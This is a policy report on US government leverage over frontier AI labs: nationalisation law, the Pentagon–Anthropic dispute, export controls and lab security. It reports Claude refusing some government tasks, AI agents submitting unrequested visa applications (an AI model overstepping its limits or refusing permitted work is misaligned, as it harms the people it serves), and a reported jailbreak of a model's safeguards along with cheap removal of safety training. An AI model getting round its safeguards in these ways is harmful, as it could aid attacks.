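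The telephone takeover also counts against the forecast that labs will stay private. Congress took less than three weeks to authorise the seizure of an entire industry, and Wilson then used the power even though the strike that was supposed to justify it had not happened.

### What the Constitution requires

A president who wanted to seize a lab today would need a law authorising it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize and operate most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute specifically authorised the order. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952) that Truman had exceeded his powers, because the decision to take private property in this way belonged to Congress.

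Courts usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against its wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during strikes and decided against it, which weakened Truman's case. If Congress debated and rejected a power to nationalise AI labs, the labs' lawyers could cite that decision to challenge a president who tried to seize them.

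But *Youngstown* protects a lab only from a president acting alone. In 1919 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold Burleson's telephone rates, which rested on a statute, even though the fighting had stopped months earlier. Congress has also given presidents some standing powers over private industry, including those in the Defense Production Act.

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally the market price, when it takes private property for public use. Anthropic was worth about $1.27 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, and investors bought OpenAI shares in March 2026 at a price that valued the company at $852 billion.

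| What the government takes | Calculation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | 0.05 × $852 billion | $42.6 billion |
| All of Anthropic | 1.00 × $1,270 billion | $1.27 trillion |
| Half of both companies | 0.50 × ($1,270 billion + $852 billion) | $1.06 trillion |
| All of both companies | $1,270 billion + $852 billion | $2.12 trillion |

The full purchase would cost about $16,000 for every American household. If the Treasury borrowed the money at 4.5%, the interest would be about $95 billion a year. The government still wouldn't own Google DeepMind, which has no market price because it is part of Alphabet.

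These figures depend heavily on when the government acts. After a crash that wiped out 90% of the two companies' value, buying them would cost $212 billion. This is one reason Schneier and Sanders's plan to nationalise labs that the market has rejected is more affordable than it first sounds. An administration could not simply frighten investors and then buy at the lower price, because courts generally try to disregard changes in value caused by the taking itself, though they might find it hard to separate that effect from an ordinary fall in AI shares.

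The government could also rent instead of buying. The 1918 resolution, reproduced on the Telephone Museum website, promised just compensation for a temporary takeover. A wartime letter in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* acknowledged that the cost of the war was an obstacle to a purchase. It suggested that the government could keep paying an annual sum and gradually buy out the owners with a special fund.

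Most forms of control cost the government far less than ownership. Courts seldom treat a regulation as a taking unless it leaves the owner with almost nothing or lets somebody else occupy the property. A law that made labs wait for official approval before each release could therefore cost shareholders billions without entitling them to compensation. Because the Fifth Amendment makes ownership expensive, it may encourage the government to control labs through rules and conditions instead of acquiring shares.

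Trade secrets have some legal protection against government disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's confidential test data were property. The government might owe compensation for disclosing data that the company had submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality, but not for data it had submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. A lab that volunteers information would need to know what promise of confidentiality, if any, the law made at the time.

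### What a buyer would get

A government that took over a lab at full price might pay for work it never receives. Courts base compensation on what the owner loses, and a lab's market value includes the work its employees are expected to do, even though they are free to resign.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former employee of a frontier lab who writes as jhallard, describes a hypothetical government takeover that goes wrong. The government first demands an existing model without the usual restrictions. Then it demands the newest one, finds that refusals are built into the weights, and forces the lab to train them out. The work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, other teams slow down while they reorganise, and investors start to doubt that the lab can pay for the computing it has ordered. The government guarantees those debts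 in return for board seats and classified work, which slows the lab further. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

The story is invented, and each step makes the next one worse, so it shows how a takeover could fail but not how likely that is. Some of the facts behind it are well established. California does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Many leading researchers are already rich enough to leave on principle. Meta hired researchers from other labs with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it still had not caught up with the leaders in early 2026, when jhallard was writing.

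Employees may not keep this bargaining power, as jhallard also points out, because labs are trying to automate their own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers would collapse if government pressure made them quit. If it were instead run by 15 executives and a lot of software, it would be more like a defence contractor, which governments know how to deal with. On this argument, a government that waited a few years might gain control of a lab without driving anyone away.

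Most of the computers that frontier labs use belong to other companies, though Google trains its models in its own data centres. Anthropic's cloud commitments of around $450 billion over seven to ten years come to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. A government that seized Anthropic would take over those bills and still depend on Amazon, Google and other suppliers to keep the machines running. This dependence makes a lab harder to seize, but it may also make labs easier to pressure, because an official could influence several of them by persuading only a few cloud companies.

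### Why it matters whether a lab is replaceable

The case for keeping labs private is most persuasive where customers have alternatives. jhallard thinks a model the government obtained today would be surpassed within three months, and within a year might be worse than one a skilled hobbyist could run at home. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights.

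A government gains little by seizing a lab if it can buy a nearly equivalent model from a competitor, or download one a few months later. By the time officials had replaced the board and vetted the staff for security clearances, much of the lab's lead might be gone. A replaceable lab also could not govern anyone, because an agency that distrusted its model's judgements could switch to a competitor's.

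The same reasoning applies to rescues, as Sacks argued when he refused OpenAI a bailout. Even Schneier and Sanders, who want failed labs to become public agencies, mention private alternatives. They suggest that OpenAI could return to its nonprofit origins, or that it and Anthropic could both become university research centres.

But the lag can be longer than the seven-month average in particular skills, and for some purposes seven months is a long time. If an intelligence agency got a model like Mythos half a year before its adversaries, it could break into many of their networks or repair many of its own. An agency may therefore badly want the best model early. That is a reason to buy early access, and it would justify a takeover only if the lab refused to sell or would not keep the model from others.

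Being replaceable also makes a lab easier to coerce. In February 2026 Trump could order agencies to stop using Anthropic's products partly because other companies would supply them. The government would have had more reason to seize a lab that no agency could do without, but such a lab could more easily have refused the government's terms.

### Pressure without a takeover

None of the legal barriers stops officials from making life difficult for an uncooperative lab. jhallard suggests they could give a favoured competitor priority for chips and electricity, or slow down visas for the lab's foreign researchers. They could also require security clearance for certain work and then exempt friendlier companies. Each decision would have an ordinary official explanation, and a judge might never see the pattern.

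Courts offer some protection. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court said that officials may not threaten private companies with regulatory action to punish speech they dislike. But Anthropic had only mixed success in court against the administration, and a smaller lab with less money might have given in at the start. Thierer uses the examples of Carr and U.S. Steel to argue against giving the government more power over AI companies, but they also suggest that it can exert a lot of pressure with the powers it already has.

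The case for private labs would be much weaker if one lab had an ability that the armed forces needed and no competitor could match for, say, two years. The government would then have a strong reason to seize the lab, and the lab would have leverage over the government. The NSA's reported use of Mythos during the ban on Anthropic's products is a mild sign of this risk, although Anthropic expected competitors to catch up within a year.

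It would also count against the private view if labs regularly delayed or altered models at officials' request, without a law or formal order. If improvised restrictions like the one on Fable 5 became routine, shareholders would still own the labs, but officials would make the decisions that Thierer wants to leave to competition.

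## How much control the US government already has

Officials can halt sales of a lab's best model within hours, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. They have had much less success in making a lab supply something against its wishes. The Cairo Review concludes from the events of 2026 that soft nationalisation of the American labs is already under way, but the same events could also be ordinary regulation and hard bargaining with a strategic industry. Which reading is right depends on what the law lets officials demand and what they actually got.

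### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it before its other customers' orders. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of these priority orders a year, mostly for routine supplies. Deliberately ignoring one is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A company that obeys is legally protected if customers sue over the resulting delays.

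A priority order could require a lab to provide computing capacity to the armed forces before other customers. Whether it could also make a lab remove a model's restrictions is less clear. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier may usually turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who rejects its normal terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. A lab would argue that a model without its refusals is a new product, and officials that it is the existing product with different settings.

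No court has had to decide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to make the company drop its safeguards, and had also threatened to label the company a security risk. He said the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude, Anthropic's family of models, as essential to national security and the other as a danger. The Pentagon carried out only the threat to label the company a security risk.

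The president can also allocate scarce materials and facilities, as happens with computing power in *AI 2027*. To control a civilian market this way, he must first find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that meeting defence needs by other means would cause real hardship in that market. Nobody has tried this with AI chips.

Presidents have used only one part of the act on the labs, its power to demand information. In an October 2023 order, President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results and their large computing clusters. The threshold for models was 10²⁶ training operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for regular reports but hadn't finished them when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

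### Procurement and export controls

The government can influence labs as a customer, without any special statute. It can refuse to buy unless a lab accepts its terms, though the lab can refuse to sell. Two supply-chain laws give the government much more power by letting officials, in some circumstances, tell defence contractors not to use a lab's products. Neither law lets the government force a company to sell anything or change its product.

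Export controls can also stop sales to private customers. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's home country. It can impose the requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company that receives a letter is likely to comply before challenging it.

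### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government. That September it demanded a model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to its later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company argued that current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy.

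The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse a lawful task when commanders needed it. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative column in PJ Media, describes evidence in the court record that Claude had refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The column also describes evidence that Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over a sensitive military operation abroad. Officials did not claim that Anthropic had secretly sabotaged anything.

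Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down in February 2026. On 4 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent Anthropic two notices designating it a supply-chain risk, each under a different law. Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that defence contractors now have to certify that they don't use Claude in military work. It adds that Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive a label more often associated with foreign adversaries. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, a small sum for a company of its size. The certification requirement may cost it more, because a large contractor might find it easier to drop Claude than to keep it out of one division.

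The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it got opposite results. The first law narrowly defines a supply-chain risk as an adversary who may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under that law. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

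The second law covers any person who could disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the technology, whatever their motive. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions but thought they made no difference. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that Anthropic had lost the work because it refused contract terms, not because it spoke up for AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

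Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. This is a serious worry for the other labs, since they too train their models to refuse some requests. The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026: *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

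For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own work and its contractors' military work, while other agencies can still buy it. But the Pentagon never got Claude without the two restrictions, which was its original demand. It could penalize Anthropic for refusing, as any powerful customer can, but it could not order the company to comply, as an owner could.

### Two directives in June

In the first week of June, Trump signed an executive order on the release of new models and a memorandum on the government's own use of AI for national security. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets both as a shift to a more "custodial" stance by an administration that had at first given the labs considerable freedom. The administration had withdrawn an earlier version of the order in late May, which The Cairo Review interprets as a sign of internal disagreement.

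The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A lab may ask whether its model is covered, then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials could therefore see a model before even the banks and software companies that get it early. The lab and the government may also choose those partners together, a choice Anthropic had largely kept to itself in Project Glasswing.

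All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly authorises no licensing or approval requirement for new models. Several law firms question how long that will last. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points to how many lasting arrangements the order creates, including the NSA's benchmarks and the review window. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether officials could use the review timetable to extract concessions from developers. Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that a lab would have little chance of challenging a decision that its model was covered, because the evidence is classified and the order contains no definite standard. Officials need to share the results only "as appropriate".

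The labs had started to cooperate before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, already had voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Microsoft agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined the testing programme, but soon took it down.

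In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company could disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum seems to respond to the quarrel with Anthropic. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, as far as the law permits, and buy models from several suppliers to avoid depending on one. An agency head can grant an exception of up to a year for urgent needs, which might cover an agency that relies on Mythos.

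These rules apply to the systems that agencies use, not to the models a lab sells to everybody else. Still, a lab that accepted them would give up the power to switch its model off if it learned that an agency was using it for a purpose the lab had forbidden, though it could complain or sue.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Trump signed an order that created no licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to impose one on Anthropic alone. The department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

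The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon. He said officials used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

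The government published no evidence that would settle the matter. CEPA, a think tank, reports that both the US and the UK had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, so Anthropic lost its product even though it had followed the voluntary procedure. In CEPA's view, the administration increases the pressure each time the company declines a request. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, which fits that view. But a partner's warning about a dangerous fault would also explain why they singled out this model.

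The letter's legal basis was shaky. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, examined the letter after Bloomberg published it. The Commerce Department had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet it barred every foreign national in the world. It also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models served.

A harder problem for the department is that Fable's users get only the model's answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Handing the weights to a foreign employee would probably count as an export. But the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Officials could reply that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers.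 The essay responds that a skilled engineer can also work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the rules on foreign nationals inside the country still exempt that version.

Rozenshtein finds the government's theory somewhat more plausible, since individual answers might contain controlled technical information, such as help with building cyberattack tools. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. The administration also weakened its own position in May 2025 by repealing a Biden-era rule that put some model weights on the control list.

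Even with clear authority, such a ban would be hard to enforce. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that a cloud model, unlike physical goods, has no warehouse to inspect or serial numbers to check. Users can hide their location with cheap software, and an American could forward the model's answers to someone abroad.

Negotiations ended the dispute before any reported court ruling. On 26 June the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in a letter that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks and to work with officials on standards for assessing models. Reuters saw the letter, and the German broadcaster DW cited it.

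A week earlier, the company Legion Legaltech had sued to overturn the directive, but because the controls are gone, a judge may see no reason to decide the case. Without a ruling, the department would remain free to threaten another lab with the same kind of letter. That lab would have to decide whether a promising legal argument was worth weeks without its main product.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

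OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in 2026 because the government asked it to. OpenAI had no public feud with the Pentagon comparable to Anthropic's, so the request is evidence that officials were not merely retaliating against Anthropic.

A request is legally weaker than an export-control letter, but it may give officials more freedom. The Commerce Department had to cite a legal basis in its letter to Anthropic, which lawyers could then dispute. If a company agrees to wait, it has nothing to challenge and outsiders have little to examine. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, other labs also had some idea of what might happen if they refused.

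The Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to advanced models and constant consultation about major launches. The essay compares this to an informal review before release. If the reports are right, the labs' belief matters more than the word "voluntary" in the June order. But a lab may also want the government's advice. If it is about to release a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, it has good reason to let banks and power companies patch their software first, and it would rather share the blame if something goes wrong.

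### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres the labs depend on, did not sign. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has told officials to use it.

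The signatories set dates for some of their promises at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor. It should also announce how it will check that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

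Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but breaking it would not in itself be illegal. A company that broke it might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies for deceiving consumers with public promises they don't keep. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the White House statement mentions no duty to publish the auditors' findings.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department

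Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

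The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biological risks and control of AI models, but they discussed no new laws or rules.

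Before the meeting, the leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate slow incident reporting or inadequate fixes. Michael is to build the reporting system. His department is still fighting Anthropic in court, so Anthropic would be reporting its failures to an official whose colleagues might use them against it.

The first case to test this approach also involved Anthropic. During tests between May and August, the company's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said in October that the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and stop it happening again, MeriTalk (2026) reported. He cited the case as a reason to consider making incident reports compulsory and said companies were responsible if their products hacked a website.

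A task force that the president creates has no power of its own to fine a company or search its files, but its leaders have such powers in their regular jobs. The FTC can demand documents and sue, and the Pentagon can cancel contracts. A lab that ignored a request from the task force would therefore be refusing several agencies at once.

The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November, under two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss. Its targets include foreign states, criminal gangs and "individual or corporate actors engaged in fraud", according to Engadget. Prosecutors will presumably spend most of their time on people who steal from labs or misuse their models. But in his June order, Trump told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, so a lab whose own agents broke into a website could also attract attention.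 A conviction would be difficult if the lab hadn't intended the break-in, because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent.

### Bills in Congress

The bills that mention nationalisation would not themselves nationalise anything. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Energy Department test advanced models and suggest ways for Congress to manage superintelligence, which could include nationalisation. Senator Blackburn's draft repeats a phrase from that bill. Bernie Sanders's plan for a public fund goes much further, though it also stops short of full ownership.

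Any new law will have to pass a Congress with large Democratic majorities. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* forecasts that Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An AI bill would normally need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto from Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

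The same article suggests that majorities that large might be possible for laws requiring incident reports to Congress, whistleblower protections and shutdown mechanisms for dangerous models. Lawmakers could also attach AI provisions to spending or defence bills that the president would find hard to veto. Whether such laws would increase government control depends partly on who receives the information. Incident reports to Congress would let legislators check the administration as well as the labs.

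### Soft nationalisation or ordinary bargaining

Many industries face stricter controls than these. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and an arms maker needs permission for most foreign sales. No federal law requires an AI lab to get approval before it releases a model. Anthropic has also done things that a state-owned company would be unlikely to do. It refused the Pentagon's terms, won a case against the government and then raised a record sum on the stock market.

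But drug regulators work from a statute and published standards that apply to every company, and they give reasons that a company can challenge. In 2026 officials dealt with the labs one at a time, by letter or request, and sometimes relied on evidence they kept secret. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress must write proper standards and a procedure. Days before the Fable letter, Amodei had himself proposed that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

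A licensing law of this kind would give the government more formal power, but it could also leave the labs more independent, because officials could block a release only for reasons stated in the law and a judge could check whether those reasons applied. Today a lab has to guess what officials will accept, and it may concede more than any court would require.

On the evidence up to early December 2026, "soft nationalisation" fairly describes what is happening to decisions about when a lab may release a powerful model and who may use it first. Officials have intervened in these decisions repeatedly, including with a lab that was on good terms with them. There is little public sign that they choose the labs' managers, direct their commercial research or set their prices, and the labs can still refuse government work. The term will fit much better if the Force recommends compulsory approval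 of releases in February, or if officials start telling labs which research to pursue.

The five tests set out at the start of this report support the same conclusion. Government influence has grown mainly on the second test, through the power to delay or withdraw a model, while ownership has not changed.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | A nonprofit foundation and private investors, including Microsoft; the government has discussed a 5% stake but bought nothing | Shareholders, with its stock on public sale since November 2026; no federal stake |
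| Who can overrule its managers? | The foundation, which appoints the board; the government had no vote but got GPT-5.6 delayed by asking | The founders through their special share, and the trust that elects most directors; the Commerce Department forced two models off the market for 18 days |
| Which public functions does it perform? | Sells AI to government, but is not known to make decisions that only the state may make | Reportedly helps the NSA with cyber operations; decided largely by itself who could defend their software with Mythos |
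| Could company and state do without each other? | Agencies could switch to rivals at some cost; the company needs chips, power and permits | The Pentagon is removing Claude, but the NSA reportedly kept using Mythos; the company can live without defence contracts, though not without permission to sell its models |
| Which law binds it? | Company law, export controls and the terms of its contracts; the First Amendment protects it against the government | The same, plus a Pentagon designation that it is still challenging in court |

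## Whether state involvement protects a lab's own secrets

Advocates of closer ties between labs and the government, such as Aschenbrenner, often argue that no company can hold off a foreign intelligence service by itself. Governments can provide some protections that a lab can't. But their involvement also gives more people access to the lab's secrets and attracts more determined spies, and several of the agencies that would protect the lab have had their own secrets stolen. Whether state involvement makes a lab more secure overall depends partly on which secrets are at risk, because weights and methods leak in different ways.

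### Why stolen weights differ from stolen blueprints

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets did not test their copy until August 1949, largely because they first had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium. China likewise still had to build an aircraft after its spies stole many of the F-35 fighter's designs through less secure suppliers, a theft that Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, describes in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024).

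A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND explained that the thief needs only enough suitable chips and a description of the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Training budgets have grown enormously since.

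The thief can also remove the safeguards. Ladish's research group spent a few hundred dollars to strip the safety training from Llama 2, which Meta had released publicly. Once copies spread, nobody can recall them. RAND cites the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Stolen weights are of limited use because they soon go out of date and serving millions of users with them would take a great many chips. Weights are also bulky, which helps the defender. If a model takes up one terabyte and the lab's hardware limits data leaving the servers that hold it to one megabyte per second, copying the whole file would take more than eleven days, during which somebody might notice.

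### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A new training method may take up only a few lines of code, and a limit on data transfer won't stop an engineer from describing it in conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's earlier work to these methods and found 44 ways to steal them. The experts they consulted thought even weak adversaries could exploit human weaknesses, such as employees' tendency to say too much at conferences or among friends.

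Software that flags unusual file transfers would not detect someone photographing a screen. In a separate case, the Department of Justice alleges that a Silicon Valley engineer took about 24 photographs of another engineer's work screen, which showed a company's trade secrets, the night before the two travelled to Iran in December 2023.

A lab's methods can be as valuable as its model weights. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab with methods two years out of date would need eight times as much computing power as the leader to match its results, and stealing the newer methods would cut its computing bill by seven-eighths.

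The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know a whole method. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of a breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their strategies secret even though a competitor could learn them in an hour's conversation. But researchers make progress partly by hearing about each other's work, so barring them from talking to colleagues hinders them much more than locking weights in a server.

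Secrecy rules aimed at spies also do little to stop researchers from taking secrets to a new employer, because it is hard to prove whether a researcher remembered an idea from her old job or developed it later.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted defences by the attacker they could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures |
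|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Encryption, multifactor login, basic training for staff |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the lab's own insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, searches for hidden devices, an insider-threat programme |
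| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated storage, no personal devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An almost completely isolated network and frequent, rigorous inspection of devices |

A lab at SL2 has no reliable defence against its own employees, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how determined an attacker they are meant to stop. A leading intelligence agency can run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but it reserves its best people and tools for a few targets.

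No lab says publicly which security level it has reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted protections meant to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale to set targets, from about SL2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks to about SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. The companies set these goals themselves, and no outsider has published an audit showing that they meet them.

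There was little sign in 2026 that any lab had reached SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of detailed requirements for that level, came out only that year, and Anthropic was still warning investors about state-sponsored hackers.

### What the state can offer

Intelligence agencies may know things that no company can find out. They intercept foreign communications and recruit foreign officials, so they may learn that a particular lab is a target before an attack begins. With a warrant, the police can also search a suspect's home and get his messages, whereas an employer mostly sees what happens on its own network.

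Government background checks go further than an employer's. Investigators look at debts, foreign contacts and past conduct, and lying to them is a crime. If a lab's methods became classified, it would also be easier to imprison anyone who leaked them. Aschenbrenner's demand that the government "lock down" the labs relied heavily on these powers. He complained that a spy could pick up important secrets at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows. He wanted researchers vetted and monitored in secure rooms, and data centres guarded like military bases and cut off from the internet. He also wanted several people to approve any code before it ran, and the NSA to carry out constant test attacks.

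Brass-Gershovich and colleagues support part of this. They say labs can take the measures at the lower three levels as ordinary companies, but the highest two may require shielded buildings, government-standard vetting and years of preparation, some of which may be impossible without government help. They leave labs to judge which methods deserve such protection.

Cost is another reason for state help. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and mentioned a RAND estimate that the necessary research could take up to five years. If he is right about the budget, a rival that didn't pay for SL5 could spend 50% more on everything else. The lab also doesn't bear the full loss from a theft, since a stolen model could help someone attack a hospital that has no connection to the lab. So even a well-run company will probably spend less on security than the public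 would want.

The government could correct this without owning a lab. A later RAND report on security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care found that capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and penalties make such rules work. A law that held every frontier lab to the same standard would remove much of the advantage of skimping on security, and a subsidy could cover part of the cost. Aschenbrenner's objection that regulation is too slow applies more to methods, which change constantly, than to guards and buildings.

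### Agencies that lost their own secrets

The agencies that would help have a discouraging record. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then handled most federal background checks, disclosed that hackers had stolen records on about 22 million people. Ladish attributes the theft to Chinese state hackers. The files included questionnaires about applicants' debts, relationships and foreign contacts, which somebody could use to blackmail them. He adds that the theft could also expose CIA officers. The CIA kept its files elsewhere, so a supposed diplomat with no record in the stolen database probably worked for the CIA.

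Vetting still produces files of this kind, though a different agency now does most of the checks. If the government vetted every leading AI researcher, it would create a list of the people worth recruiting, along with their weaknesses.

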